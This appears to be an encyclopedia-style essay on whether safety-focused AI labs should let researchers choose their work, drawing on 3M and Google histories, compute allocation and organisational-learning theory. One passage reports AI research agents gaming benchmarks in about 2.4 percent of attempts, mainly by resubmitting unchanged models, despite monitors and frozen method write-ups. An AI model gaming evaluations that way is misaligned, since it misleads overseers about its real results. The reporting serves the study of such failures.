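# Researcher autonomy and directed agendas in safety-focused AI labs

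## Autonomy, direction and what makes a safety-focused lab different

A safety-focused AI lab is an organisation that develops or studies advanced artificial intelligence and states safety as a central purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Besides the people who make models more capable and those who sell them, such a lab employs safety researchers, who look for ways a model could deceive its users, escape control or help someone do serious harm, and try to prevent these outcomes. The head of safety research can let researchers choose what to work on (researcher autonomy), or can set the problems and priorities and assign people to them (a directed agenda).

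Lab leaders do not always feel able to direct research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once said "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything", as quoted in Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety. By his account, researchers work on what they want. The popular case for giving them that freedom relies on stories about employee free time at 3M and Google. But a safety lab must also ensure that its researchers can report bad news and that their work stays focused on safety while the company around them sells models.

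### The five parts of autonomy

A lab can grant researchers some kinds of autonomy without granting others. After studying corporate laboratories in the United States and Britain, Bailyn (1984), in *Autonomy in the Industrial R&D Lab*, distinguished strategic autonomy, the freedom to set one's own research agenda, from operational autonomy, the freedom to attack a given problem by one's own means within given resource limits. Eighteen technical staff at one consumer-products company rated themselves on both. Seven reported more operational than strategic autonomy, five reported the reverse, and six reported equal levels. A sample this small, self-reported and from a single firm, is weak evidence, and the two freedoms tended to go together (a correlation of 0.48), but people clearly can have one without the other.

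Bailyn thought that managers tended to grant the wrong kind of autonomy. They saw their recruits as academic scientists, so they promised free choice of problems and gave few clear assignments, but then controlled the work through approvals. One researcher did a perfect job and still failed because "it was the wrong job to do". Only five of the 30 people Bailyn interviewed in depth at two labs wanted the academic kind of autonomy. AI safety researchers may well differ, since some chose the field because of a particular problem.

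Her definition takes resources as given. In an AI lab, resources are a large part of what people argue about, so a finer split helps. Take an invented researcher, Ines, who suspects that her lab's newest model behaves better under test than in ordinary use. She could have any of these:

- Autonomy over the problem: she may drop her current project and pursue the suspicion.
- Autonomy over method: her manager assigned the question, but she decides whether to compare transcripts, retrain a small model or examine the large one's internal activity.
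- Autonomy over time: nobody asks what she does on Fridays.
- Autonomy over compute, the processing power for training, running and studying models: she may start runs up to a set quota without applying to anyone.
- Autonomy over publication: she may post her result, including one that embarrasses the lab, without anyone's approval.

One lab might let a researcher choose her question and method and give her every Friday for her own work, but make her apply for any run that costs more than a few hundred dollars. Another might assign her the question, then give her a generous compute quota and a written promise to publish whatever she finds. Most people would say the first lab gives her more freedom, but the second is more likely to find out how the model behaves.

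Publication terms already vary from person to person. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith describes the terms he negotiated before joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He needs sign-off for public writing about his work there, but he may write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. The restriction covers the subject on which he will have the most inside knowledge. He also expects some friction from informal social pressure, which no sign-off agreement removes.

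### Exploration, exploitation and slack

Exploration means searching for new ideas or methods whose benefits are uncertain and distant. A team that tries to infer a model's aims from its internal activity, without knowing whether the approach will work, is exploring. Exploitation means refining and using what already works, which brings quicker and more certain results. Running an established set of tests on every new model before release is an example. Slack is time, money or equipment beyond what current tasks require. Exploration usually depends on slack, because work that is unlikely to succeed is hard to justify under a deadline.

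Autonomy is only loosely linked to exploration, and direction to exploitation. A manager can assign a project that is unlikely to succeed and protect the people who work on it, while a researcher who is free to choose but needs a paper by spring may pick a low-risk project.

### Two separate failures

Safety research inside a company can go wrong in at least two ways. It can lose rigour, which here means how readily the research could show that its author or employer is wrong, and how likely they would be to report that result. It can also drift toward capabilities, as people, compute or questions gradually shift from safety to work that improves products or model performance. Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable, regardless of how safe they are.

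Suppose that Ines, who is free to choose her own problems, studies why the model ignores parts of long instructions. She reports every failed experiment. Her fix also makes the product noticeably better, the product team lends her chips, and two years later her whole group works on instruction-following. Her work is still rigorous, but it has drifted away from safety. Now suppose that a manager orders a colleague to test whether the model hides its own mistakes, sets the pass mark beforehand and sends the result to the board whatever it is. The colleague did rigorous safety work without choosing the problem. Direction can also fail, for example if a different manager commissions the same assessment and quietly drops the test that the model fails.

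*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a real case of assigned work with strong checks, although the researchers were AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were given ten known faults to fix, including sycophancy, a model's habit of caving to a user's stated belief. Humans set the benchmarks and the agents chose the training methods. Before each training run, the agent had to write up its method, and the system froze that text so that the explanation couldn't be changed to fit later results. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and another compared it with the write-up. The operating system blocked the agents' access to one further benchmark, which tested whether the fix held up elsewhere. Even so, 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent) involved cheating, most often by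 resubmitting an unchanged model because the score was noisy and might come out higher.

None of those checks depends on who picked the problem. They cover only part of rigour, though, because a training method that fails in this set-up embarrasses nobody at Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked. Frozen write-ups do not show whether a lab would release a result that did embarrass it. They also do not detect drift, so someone has to track how the lab allocates its staff and chips.

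### How a safety lab differs from 3M or Google

Ordinary companies that give researchers free time expect it to lead to something they can sell. Safety research often leads instead to a warning, such as that a model could help an amateur break into a network or that a test no longer works. A lab can't sell these warnings, and acting on them can be expensive.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) quantifies one such case. On 7 August 2026, the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical capabilities for cyberattack, and it confined work on Astra to higher-security environments. Over the following week, in the training workloads it analysed, the allocation of processors to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the reduction. The warning therefore changed what people worked on,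 and most of the freed compute went to other research. OpenAI classifies that research by model, not by purpose, so it is unclear whether any of it was safety work.

Safety research methods can also improve products. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully, for example, is both a safety measure and a selling point. Arb Research lists one agenda whose followers seek methods that improve both capabilities and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend). At most labs, the post-training teams that prepare models for customers also do another broad kind of alignment work, which adjusts a model by optimising its outputs. An ordinary company would welcome this overlap, but in a safety lab it makes drift from safety toward product work hard to notice, even for the researchers who are drifting.

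Then there is compute. A free afternoon goes a long way when the materials are cheap, but many questions about large models need large runs. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips among capability research (a share *x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), so that

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

Extra compute for safety has to come from serving customers or advancing the frontier, and safety compute in itself does neither. There is little spare compute, since Anthropic reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. OpenAI promised safety 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023, while Anthropic reported that safety accounted for about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026.

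How much can a researcher learn without chips? Gan assumes that safety learning, relative to a lab that gives safety 5 percent of its compute, follows

*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½√(*s*/0.05).

Doubling the share to 10 percent raises learning by about a fifth. Cutting it to zero halves learning, and what remains comes from work such as studying models the lab has already deployed. These figures are assumptions, not measurements, and an average over a whole lab hides the differences inside it. Someone who works on theory may lose almost nothing. If Ines's question needs a large training run, she can design the experiment on her free Fridays but cannot run it.

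Scarce compute and overlapping methods also interact. Gan tested fixed compute rules on 13 hypothetical versions of safety research, each time for a regulator who must commit before knowing which version is true. In the ten versions where safety work does nothing for capability, the rule chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the catastrophe risk that an informed regulator could reach with the same set of rules. Where safety work does advance capability, the gap was as large as 5.9 points at the main budget and under the main assumptions. The overlap that invites drift also means that safety work slows the lab less, so an informed regulator would choose more of it. The risk levels come from a scenario with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed and are not forecasts. The more useful finding is that, in this exercise, knowing whether safety work feeds capability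 was more valuable than knowing whether it is unproductive.

### What automated research does to free time

AI systems now do part of the research themselves, so the value of a free day depends partly on the researcher's budget for using them. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents did fewer workdays than humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. At the median rate, the agents alone would cost over $30,000 a year per person for one free day a week. Without that budget, researchers would spend their free day without the help their colleagues have.

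Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same point about doing research, which "now costs almost nothing in human time" but still requires compute. Its main example is the safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored attempts by how much they narrowed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. Agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

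Chen and colleagues put the price of an agent even lower, at about $4 an hour for model time, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. They asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods for the same benchmarks. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the humans attempted. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 tries. More relevant to autonomy, thirty runs in which agents started from a human's idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction. On problems with good benchmarks, a researcher's freedom to choose methods therefore seems to be becoming less valuable, but someone still has to choose the problem and how to measure success. The agents also explored little when they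 were free to choose methods, and 98 percent of their proposals against sycophancy used the same basic approach.

Many safety problems have no good benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which people delegate a larger share of alignment research to agents with each model generation. Chen and colleagues cite its argument that this can be dangerous where the work is hard to supervise, because human judgment is flawed and people miss the agents' errors. Human control over research methods therefore stays valuable for longer in work that is hard to supervise.

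Researchers disagree about how much compute will limit AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether cognitive labour and compute are complements in AI research, so that more of one achieves little without the other. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one described a backlog of tasks already waiting for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues instead that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than in the fields economists have measured. If so, researchers with free time can look for experiments that need less compute. But the AI agents that would supply most of that labour also need compute. Either way, whoever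 allocates compute has growing influence over which questions people can study, whatever the lab's policy on choosing problems.

### Evidence on the choice

The most direct test would randomly assign safety teams to free or directed agendas and compare their work some years later. Without such a test, the evidence is indirect. Company histories can establish what 3M and Google really allowed, but people retell the successes more often than the projects that went nowhere. Researchers can use formal models to work out when a manager gains by giving up control, though the results apply only as far as the models' assumptions fit a lab. Experiments and natural experiments give the best evidence of cause and effect, but usually in settings that differ from AI safety.

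Surveys and company data on exploration and exploitation cover many organisations, but causes are hard to separate from coincidences in them, and a firm's profits or patents are a poor guide to whether it heeds warnings. Other industries where safety staff have worked under commercial pressure offer a better comparison for that. The AI labs' own records bear most directly on the question, but there are few labs, and much of the record comes from people with a stake in the answer. Measuring what safety teams produce and how much compute they get can reveal drift, if the person measuring can tell safety work from capabilities work.

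## Company histories: 3M's 15 percent rule and Google's 20 percent time

The manufacturer 3M encourages technical staff to spend up to 15 percent of their working hours on projects they choose. Google later adopted a larger version, 20 percent time, or one day a week. The argument for both schemes is that managers cannot foresee which ideas will matter, so giving able people some unsupervised time should lead to products that no manager would have ordered. The usual examples are masking tape, Scotch tape and the Post-it Note at 3M, and Gmail, the advertising service AdSense and Google News at Google.

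People who ran the schemes have made large claims for them. In 3M's *Century of Innovation* (2002), Bill Coyne, a former head of research, credits this kind of individual initiative with most of the inventions the company depends on. Google's founders told investors in 2004 that many of the company's significant advances had come about this way, according to Business Insider's *The truth about Google's famous '20% time' policy*. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice president, said in Stanford eCorner's filmed talk *License to Pursue Dreams* (2006) that half of what Google launched in the second half of 2005 came out of 20 percent time. If a fifth of the hours really produced half of the launches, a lab that assigns all of its researchers' time is wasting much of their ability.

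How strongly a product supports this argument depends on whether it came after the rule, whether its inventor made it in free time, who paid to develop it, and how many other free-time projects failed.

### Drew's tapes and the origin of the rule

Accounts differ on when 3M's rule began. The Irish Times' *Slack time at work does not mean workers are slacking* dates it to 1948, when William McKnight headed the company, while Berkun's *Thoughts on Google's 20% time* puts it in the 1950s. 3M's own publicity piece, *How to enable innovation in the workplace*, calls the rule unwritten, which may explain the lack of a firm date.

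Richard Drew invented masking tape in 1925 and transparent Scotch tape in 1930, before either date given for the 15 percent rule. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Invention of Scotch Tape Led to a Revolution* (2019), Drew was delivering sandpaper samples to a car body shop when he heard painters swearing at the glued-on paper they used to cover parts of a car. He promised them something better and spent two years on it. McKnight told him to return to his regular job. Drew did, but kept experimenting in his own time.

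Former research managers at 3M trace the 15 percent rule to this episode, which persuaded McKnight to let technical staff disagree with management and experiment. The tapes therefore came before the rule, so they are at most evidence that an employee could defy his boss and keep his job, not that the rule works.

McKnight later gave Drew far more freedom, letting him hire a few colleagues and set up the Products Fabrication Laboratory, where these self-described misfits could try almost anything. Their work led to surgical tape, face masks and reflective sheeting for road signs. Art Fry, who later helped invent the Post-it Note, credited the lab with technologies behind 20 percent of 3M's sales in 2000. Fry was an admirer of the lab, but if his estimate is roughly right, it supports giving a few chosen people all of their time, a budget and a top executive's protection, though it is weak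 evidence about the effects of giving everyone a few spare hours.

3M's history also includes successes that began as orders. Around 1929 McKnight bought a competitor that owned a mountain of quartz and asked his laboratory staff how to make it profitable. George Swenson, a 24-year-old chemist, got the job of producing coloured roofing granules that would not fade. The granule business became 3M's first separate division. During the Second World War the US government cut off natural rubber for commercial use, and the search for substitutes led to 3M's acrylate adhesives, which a retired vice president called "a whole new platform". Both products succeeded commercially, as masking tape had, but business writers rarely present them as lessons in managing researchers.

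### The twelve years of the Post-it Note

The Post-it Note came after the 15 percent rule, and free time played a part in it. In 1968 Spencer Silver, a chemist in 3M's central research laboratory, made an adhesive that held paper weakly and peeled off cleanly. This was assigned work. The University of Colorado's *Origins* (2013) quotes Silver as saying that developing adhesives was part of his job and that the company wanted stronger ones. His was too weak, and he spent about five years showing it to colleagues in search of another use. According to Berkun's *How the Post-it Note Was Invented*, he pitched it to a new boss, Geoff Nicholson, in 1973 as a coating for bulletin boards.

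Fry, who worked in product development, heard Silver lecture on the adhesive. Fry sang in a church choir, and the paper slips that marked his hymns kept falling out. SermonCentral's *The Post-It Note* reprints Fry's recollection that in 1974 he thought of using Silver's adhesive to make a better bookmark. Minnesota Historical Society's *Post-it Notes* dates the idea to 1973. Fry soon began writing messages on his bookmarks and realised that he had a new kind of note.

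According to 3M's history, Fry used his 15 percent time to work on the technical and manufacturing problems. The adhesive tended to come off on whatever the note touched, and 3M had no equipment that could precisely coat something as uneven as paper. His boss, Bob Molenda, also found him time and money for the project, and two colleagues, Henry Courtney and Roger Merrill, worked out how to keep the adhesive on the note. Developing products was also Fry's ordinary job, so it is hard to separate his 15 percent time from his regular duties.

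After that the note needed advocates. Fry handed out samples around the company, and Nicholson made sure that senior executives' secretaries got some. In 1977 3M tested the product in four cities under the name Press 'n Peel, with poor results. Joe Ramey, a new division vice president, travelled with Nicholson to one of the test markets to find out why, and they concluded that people had to try the notes before they would want them. Giving away enough samples was expensive, so Ramey skipped the usual approvals and asked the chief executive, Lew Lehr, for the money. In Boise, Idaho, in 1978, about 90 percent of those who tried the notes said they would buy them, and 3M launched them nationally in 1980.

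Fry's free time may well have been necessary to turn the adhesive into a product. But it covers only one part of a twelve-year development that began with an assigned project and nearly ended with a failed market test, before an executive with access to the chief executive rescued the product. Freedom alone had not been enough years earlier, when Ray Hunder experimented with an adhesive-edged memo pad in Drew's laboratory. He had much more freedom there than Fry did, but 3M's history treats his pad only as a forerunner.

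A much less famous invention fits the rule better. Len Volin, a 3M engineer, used his 15 percent time to develop a machine that slit adhesive tape into rolls as the factory made it, so 3M no longer had to store the tape in giant rolls and cut it later. He built the first model from his child's Tinkertoys and a working prototype in the hallway of a house he was building. 3M had a production machine two years after he had the idea. By his estimate, each of the seven now in use saves about $1 million a year. Volin used his free time for exploitation, making an existing process cheaper.

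It is unclear how much free time 3M's 15 percent rule gave employees in practice. Les Krogh, a former head of research, used to tell sceptical visitors that employees with deadlines would take their 15 percent on Saturdays or Sundays. According to an Irish Times article, former chief executive George Buckley said the time amounts to about 5 percent, because many staff choose not to use it.

### Sales targets and seed money

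3M gave employees free time and let them choose many of their projects, but management set specific targets for the combined results. According to *3M Corporation*, a 2002 teaching case from the Tuck School of Business, each business unit had to earn 30 percent of its revenue from products introduced in the previous four years, and managers' bonuses depended on how well they met this target. An earlier version of the target used a five-year window.

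An employee with a promising idea could ask the manager of their business unit for seed capital. If that manager refused, the employee could try any other unit, and then apply to the corporate office for a Genesis Grant of up to $50,000. 3M made about 90 of these grants a year, so they cost at most $4.5 million annually. That was less than half a percent of the research budget, based on sales of $16.7 billion in 2000 and research spending of 6 to 7 percent of sales. Large projects needed much more money. The researchers behind 3M's multilayer optical film, which brightens computer screens, won two Genesis Grants, and several groups inside the company also helped pay for the work.

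3M combined the 15 percent rule with research spending about twice that of a typical manufacturer, a promise that people on failed ventures would get their old jobs back, and higher pay for managers if new products sold. Any of these could account for part of 3M's record, and we cannot separate their effects using the company's history alone.

The sales target for new products is the part of 3M's system that matters most to a safety lab that wants to copy it. A manager whose bonus depends on new products has a reason to consider an odd idea like sticky notes, but not to pay for a study that might delay a launch. If a lab adopted free time without the target, researchers might find nobody willing to fund the second stage of their work. If it also adopted the target and counted model improvements as new products, it would be paying managers to let safety research drift toward capabilities.

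Such targets also depend on what counts as new. By 2000 customers could buy Post-it Notes in 27 sizes, 18 colours and 20 fragrances. A new fragrance and a new adhesive could both help a manager reach the 30 percent target, unless someone checks how different the products are.

### Six Sigma at 3M, 2001 to 2005

In December 2000, 3M's board hired the company's first chief executive from outside, James McNerney of General Electric. He brought Six Sigma, a set of statistical techniques for removing variation and defects from a process. The next month, the Star Tribune (2001) reported that 3M would adopt it across the whole company and streamline how products moved from research to market.

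*At 3M, A Struggle Between Efficiency And Creativity* (Hindo, 2007) describes how Six Sigma affected researchers who were used to following their own ideas. A couple of months into a project, Steven Boyd had to fill a "red book" with scores of pages about the commercial uses of his idea, the size of its market and possible manufacturing problems. Boyd and other former employees said that safe, incremental work began to win out over more speculative research. Larry Wendling, a vice president in charge of research, said that some people in the laboratory invented Six Sigma projects just to fill their quota.

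3M had long prided itself on getting at least a third of its sales from products less than five years old. By 2007 the share had fallen to a quarter. Fry blamed Six Sigma. He estimated that only one raw idea in 5,000 or 6,000 becomes a successful business, and the programme treated the rest as waste. Buckley, who became chief executive after McNerney left for Boeing in 2005, exempted research scientists from the Six Sigma objectives and raised the research budget by 20 percent.

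The effect of tighter control over researchers is hard to isolate here because too much else changed at the same time. McNerney cut 8,000 jobs, about 11 percent of the workforce. Capital spending fell from $980 million to $677 million by 2003, and research spending stayed at a little over $1 billion a year while the company grew. Cuts like these could reduce the number of new products even if every remaining researcher had complete freedom. Hindo does not report that McNerney abolished the 15 percent rule, so the case is at best a test of the effects of paperwork and tight budgets.

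Slow product development also makes it hard to measure McNerney's effect on innovation. The Post-it Note took twelve years from adhesive to launch. Many of the products that counted as new in 2003 must have started in the 1990s, before McNerney arrived, and some of the harm from his tenure would only have appeared after 2007. Boston Consulting Group ranked 3M as the world's most innovative company in 2004, in the middle of the Six Sigma years, and seventh in 2007. Either the programme took years to do damage or 3M's reputation took years to reflect it, and the rankings don't show which.

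The fall in new products' share of sales is also less dramatic in dollars. The Tuck case puts sales of new products at about $5.6 billion in 2000. In Buckley's first year, they made up a quarter of total sales of close to $23 billion, or about $5.7 billion. Sales of new products were therefore about the same in both years, while sales of older products grew. The comparison is rough and makes the later year look better than it was, because it ignores inflation and because the 2000 figure covers four years of new products and the later one five. The figures suggest stagnation rather than collapse, though stagnation is still bad for a company that depends on new products.

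The critics Hindo quoted had personal reasons to be unhappy with 3M. Boyd and Michael Mucci both lost their jobs in 2004. Mucci, who said that nothing like the Post-it Note could have come out of the new system, was also suing the company for age discrimination. McNerney declined to comment. Profits grew by an average of 22 percent a year during his tenure.

To isolate the effect of Six Sigma, a researcher would need similar companies that did not adopt it, or divisions of 3M that adopted it at different times. Mary Benner and Michael Tushman's study of patents at paint and photography companies, which Hindo cites, at least covers more than one firm. Even good evidence against 3M's reviews would not count against every kind of review. Boyd had to answer questions about markets and manufacturing while his idea was still half-formed, whereas a safety lab might require researchers to write down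 in advance what result would prove them wrong.

### Gmail, AdSense and Google News

Gmail was an assigned project, although it is the best-known product attributed to 20 percent time. In *How Gmail Happened* (McCracken, 2014), its creator, Paul Buchheit, says it was "an official charge" from the very beginning. He started in August 2001, another engineer joined him a month or two later, and about a dozen people were working on it when it launched in April 2004. Many colleagues thought email was a distraction from search, or that it would provoke Microsoft into crushing Google. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, supported it throughout. Buchheit had tried to write a web-based email program on his own in about 1996, before he joined Google, but got bored after a couple of weeks.

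Gmail had trouble getting computers even though it was an official project with the founders behind it. Buchheit said the team could not get many machines because people doubted Gmail could launch, and it could not launch without machines. It finally ran on 300 old computers that nobody else at Google wanted, enough for only 10,000 users, as he recalled to Liedtke (2024) in *A 20-year email revolution that began on April Fool's Day*. The same could easily happen to a safety team that has a clear assignment but no claim on the lab's chips.

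The evidence on the origin of AdSense, which places advertisements on web pages according to their content, is thin. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of a Wikipedia article, attributes the idea to Buchheit, who wanted suitable advertisements to run in Gmail. It says that Susan Wojcicki then assembled a group of developers who built the service in their 20 percent time. If that is right, the idea came from an assigned project and developers used their 20 percent time to build it, which is the reverse of how people usually imagine the scheme working.

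Google News comes closest to the popular story. Krishna Bharat, a research scientist at Google, was at a conference in New Orleans on 11 September 2001 and could not get home because flights were grounded. In Riptide's *Krishna Bharat*, an oral history interview, he recalls spending the time following the news and finding it exhausting to compare coverage across many websites. By mid-November he had a prototype that collected articles from 150 sources and grouped those about the same event. Rediff reported in 2002 that he had written it for his own use and then shared it with colleagues, and no manager seems to have asked for it.

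Bharat's project, however, was closely related to his earlier work and to a problem Google had already recognised. He had spent the previous two years on web search and had built a personalised online newspaper as a graduate student, and Google had realised that its news search worked badly. Once executives took an interest, he could also draw on the company's resources. His colleague Jeff Dean had been building a system to index web pages in real time and needed something to try it on. Google News launched in September 2002 with 4,500 sources. Bharat had produced the prototype on his own initiative, but the rest depended on technology that Google had built for search. He said that building the service from scratch would have taken thousands of people.

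Some smaller products can be traced more clearly to 20 percent time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts Defends Google's 20% Time* (2013) reports that Cutts, a manager at Google, said Avichal Garg got Google Transit going in his 20 percent time while his main job was on the team that fights web spam. Transit directions became a major attraction of Google Maps and led to an open format that public transport authorities use to publish their timetables.

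### Counting launches

Because so few products are well documented, the evidence for 20 percent time depends heavily on Mayer's claim about half of Google's launches. She explained her method in an interview with Eckoff (2008), in *Google at 10*. Someone had asked her to quantify the results of 20 percent time, so she went through six months of Google's launch calendar, tagged each item by where the idea had come from, and found that more than half came from 20 percent time. Since a fifth of the hours had produced half of the launches, she concluded that free time yielded two and a half times what one would expect.

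The count mixes products with features, so a new button could count as much as a new email service. It is also based on where ideas originated, while the conclusion is about hours worked. Suppose an engineer builds a rough version of a feature on five free Fridays, and a team of four then spends six months preparing it for release. Under Mayer's tag, the whole launch would count as a product of free time, even though nearly all the labour was assigned. She described this pattern in the same interview, saying that a couple of people build a prototype and Google adds resources if it becomes popular.

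The assumption about hours is also doubtful. According to a later book by Laszlo Bock, Google's head of human resources, only about 10 percent of staff were using the scheme when the company last checked. If the same had been true in 2005, and each of those people took a full day a week, free projects would have used 2 percent of Google's working hours and produced half of its launches, 25 times the expected share. Use was probably higher in 2005, but enthusiasm could not plausibly explain a difference that large. More likely, many launches began in someone's 20 percent time and then used a great deal of other people's assigned time.

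Mayer tagged the launches herself, for a scheme she was defending, and neither of her accounts lists them, so outsiders cannot check her tags. Her claim also became broader over time. According to Fortune (2011), she was by then saying that about half of Google's product launches originate in 20 percent time, without mentioning that she had based the claim on six months in 2005.

### What 20 percent time was like in practice

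In spring 2013 Mayer, by then chief executive of Yahoo, told her new employees that the "dirty little secret" of 20 percent time was that it was really 120 percent time, meaning work "beyond your regular job". She was announcing a contest for new product ideas, with bonuses of $250,000, and warning staff not to neglect their regular work for it, so she had a reason to emphasise the extra hours. Business Insider's *The 'Dirty Little Secret' About Google's 20% Time, According To Marissa Mayer* presents the remark as a debunking, but it differs little from her account in the 2006 talk, where she said that people rarely took a fixed day a week and often worked on their projects in the evenings or at weekends.

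A few months later the news site Quartz declared 20 percent time "as good as dead", and engineers at Google objected. Quartz's *Google engineers insist 20% time is not dead* collects their anonymous replies. One engineer, who had used the scheme for more than seven years, said that nobody in engineering needed permission, but agreed that it was as good as dead because Google's performance measurement system made using it "a losing move". This engineer said that people really needed 40 percent time, half to do the project and half to tell everyone about it. Another engineer thought that 120 percent time was a fair description of the scheme.

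Other accounts conflict with the claim about permission. A commenter on Berkun's article said that projects needed management approval and had to appear in weekly status reports. Both versions could be true, since Google had no written guidelines and managers varied widely. Formal permission may have mattered less than the performance system, because managers would not need to forbid free projects if employees could see that the projects didn't help them get promoted.

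One of the engineers in the Quartz article described the main benefit as access to computing. Google's infrastructure and software tools let a person working alone build and test systems that would otherwise have been out of reach. This suggests that an AI lab with chips to spare could give researchers some independence without changing their working hours, by letting each person use a modest amount of compute without approval.

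Google later tried a more formal arrangement, an incubator called Area 120, where employees could work full time on the kind of projects that others did in their 20 percent time. When the Irish Times article appeared in 2018, Google said the original scheme still existed alongside it. Google cancelled about half of Area 120's projects in 2022 and laid off most of the unit's staff in January 2023. Having a separate unit meant that people didn't have to do two jobs at once, but it also gave executives a single item to cut when they wanted to save money. Free time spread across a company is harder to abolish in one decision, though deadlines and performance reviews can gradually reduce it without anyone deciding to.

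### Missing failures and missing comparisons

These histories suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging a method only by its successes. Failures are unusually hard to recover at both companies because the staff's freedom depended on privacy. 3M's staff did not have to tell a manager what they were working on, and Google did not track hours, so no one could count what the time produced.

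The few available numbers are guesses. The engineer who had used 20 percent time for seven years thought that 20 to 40 percent of their projects had produced real results. Fry estimated that it took 5,000 to 6,000 raw ideas to produce one successful business. The estimates measure different things, because a useful tool for colleagues is a much lower bar than a new business, and most raw ideas never become projects. Fry's figure still helps to illustrate survivorship bias. If 10,000 employees each had one idea, his ratio would give the company about two successful businesses, and people would retell those two stories for decades without hearing about the other 9,998 ideas.

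Even a complete list of failures would not show what the same people would have invented under direction. Directed projects fail too, so a high failure rate is an argument against free time only if the alternative does better. Nor does the rule guarantee success. In the late 1990s, before McNerney took over, 3M had its 15 percent rule, its seed money and its tolerance of failure, yet Hindo describes erratic profits, a bloated staff and a share price that barely moved through a stock market boom.

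Much of the evidence also comes from companies that stand to benefit from the story. 3M published its own history, and McNerney signed its opening message in 2002, while his managers were training thousands of employees in Six Sigma. The Tuck case says that 3M has "developed a series of legends" about failures that turned into breakthroughs. Such legends encourage staff and impress customers even if the details are wrong. They also persist after they have been corrected, as when the Irish Times credited Gmail to 20 percent time in 2018, four years after Buchheit had told McCracken otherwise.

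The best reply is that the rule's purpose was its effect on staff, not the products that came out of it. Mayer said in 2006 that what mattered was engineers seeing that the company trusted them and wanted them to explore, not the exact percentage. Bock similarly thought that "the idea of 20 percent time is more important than the reality of it". On this view, the rule helps to attract inventive people and makes them bolder in their assigned work, even if they never use the free time. The correction about Gmail does not refute this argument, which would also explain why a scheme that only a tenth of the staff use could still be worth keeping.

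The claim is plausible, but it needs different evidence, on whether people join or stay because of the rule and whether they take more risks once they are there. Company anecdotes don't settle either question, and studies of slack time are a better source. The rule can also fail as a signal of trust. Google's engineers could take the policy to mean that the company wanted them to explore, and then see in their performance reviews that exploring was not rewarded. In a safety lab, that lesson could do more harm than the loss of a few products, because researchers who have learned that unassigned work hurts their careers may also hesitate to pursue a worrying result that nobody asked them to look for.

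## Formal theory: when letting researchers choose pays

The histories of 3M and Google do not show what the same people would have produced under direction. An economist using a formal model can calculate the outcome with and without direction, after specifying what the researchers know, what they want and what their managers can see. None of the four models discussed here was designed for AI labs, and each relies on at least one assumption that may not hold in a safety lab.

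### Slow conformity and shared knowledge

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation of 50 people trying to learn 30 facts about the world. Each fact is randomly set to 1 or −1. Each member starts out believing 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) about each fact, with equal probability. The organisation also has a "code", meaning its rules, procedures and accepted opinions, which starts neutral on every fact.

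Two learning rates govern what happens next. The first, *p*₁, is the speed at which members conform. Whenever the code holds an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts the code's opinion in that period with probability *p*₁. The other rate, *p*₂, is the speed at which the code learns from members, and it learns only from those whose beliefs match reality on more facts than its own. If the members of this better-informed group who disagree with the code about a fact outnumber those who agree by *k*, the code changes with probability

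1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ.

In the basic version of the model, nobody observes the world directly, and nobody joins or leaves. The organisation can therefore learn only from its members' initial beliefs, which are as often wrong as right. The code has to take up the correct beliefs before members abandon them to conform. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, whether or not it is right, and learning stops.

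March ran each setting 80 times. When members conformed quickly, they agreed sooner, but the organisation ended up with less knowledge. The results were by far the best when members conformed slowly and the code was quickly updated with what they knew.

This happens because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. Suppose the code is wrong about one fact, and four of five better-informed members know the truth. With *p*₂ at 0.1, the code has a 27 percent chance of correcting itself in that period. If it doesn't, its chance in the next period depends on how many of the four still disagree with it. With *p*₁ at 0.1, between three and four do on average, so the code's next chance is nearly as good. With *p*₁ at 0.9, fewer than one does on average, and the error will probably become permanent. In this simulation, the code can correct an error only when most of the better-informed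 members disagree with it.

Conforming still makes sense for each individual, since the code is usually more accurate than the average member. March also simulated organisations that mixed fast and slow conformers, and these ended up with more knowledge than organisations where everyone conformed at the mixed group's average rate. Before agreement set in, most of the improvement came from the slow conformers, but the fast ones got most of the benefit. Because researchers would do better for themselves by agreeing, a lab that wants some of them to hold out against its consensus probably has to protect them.

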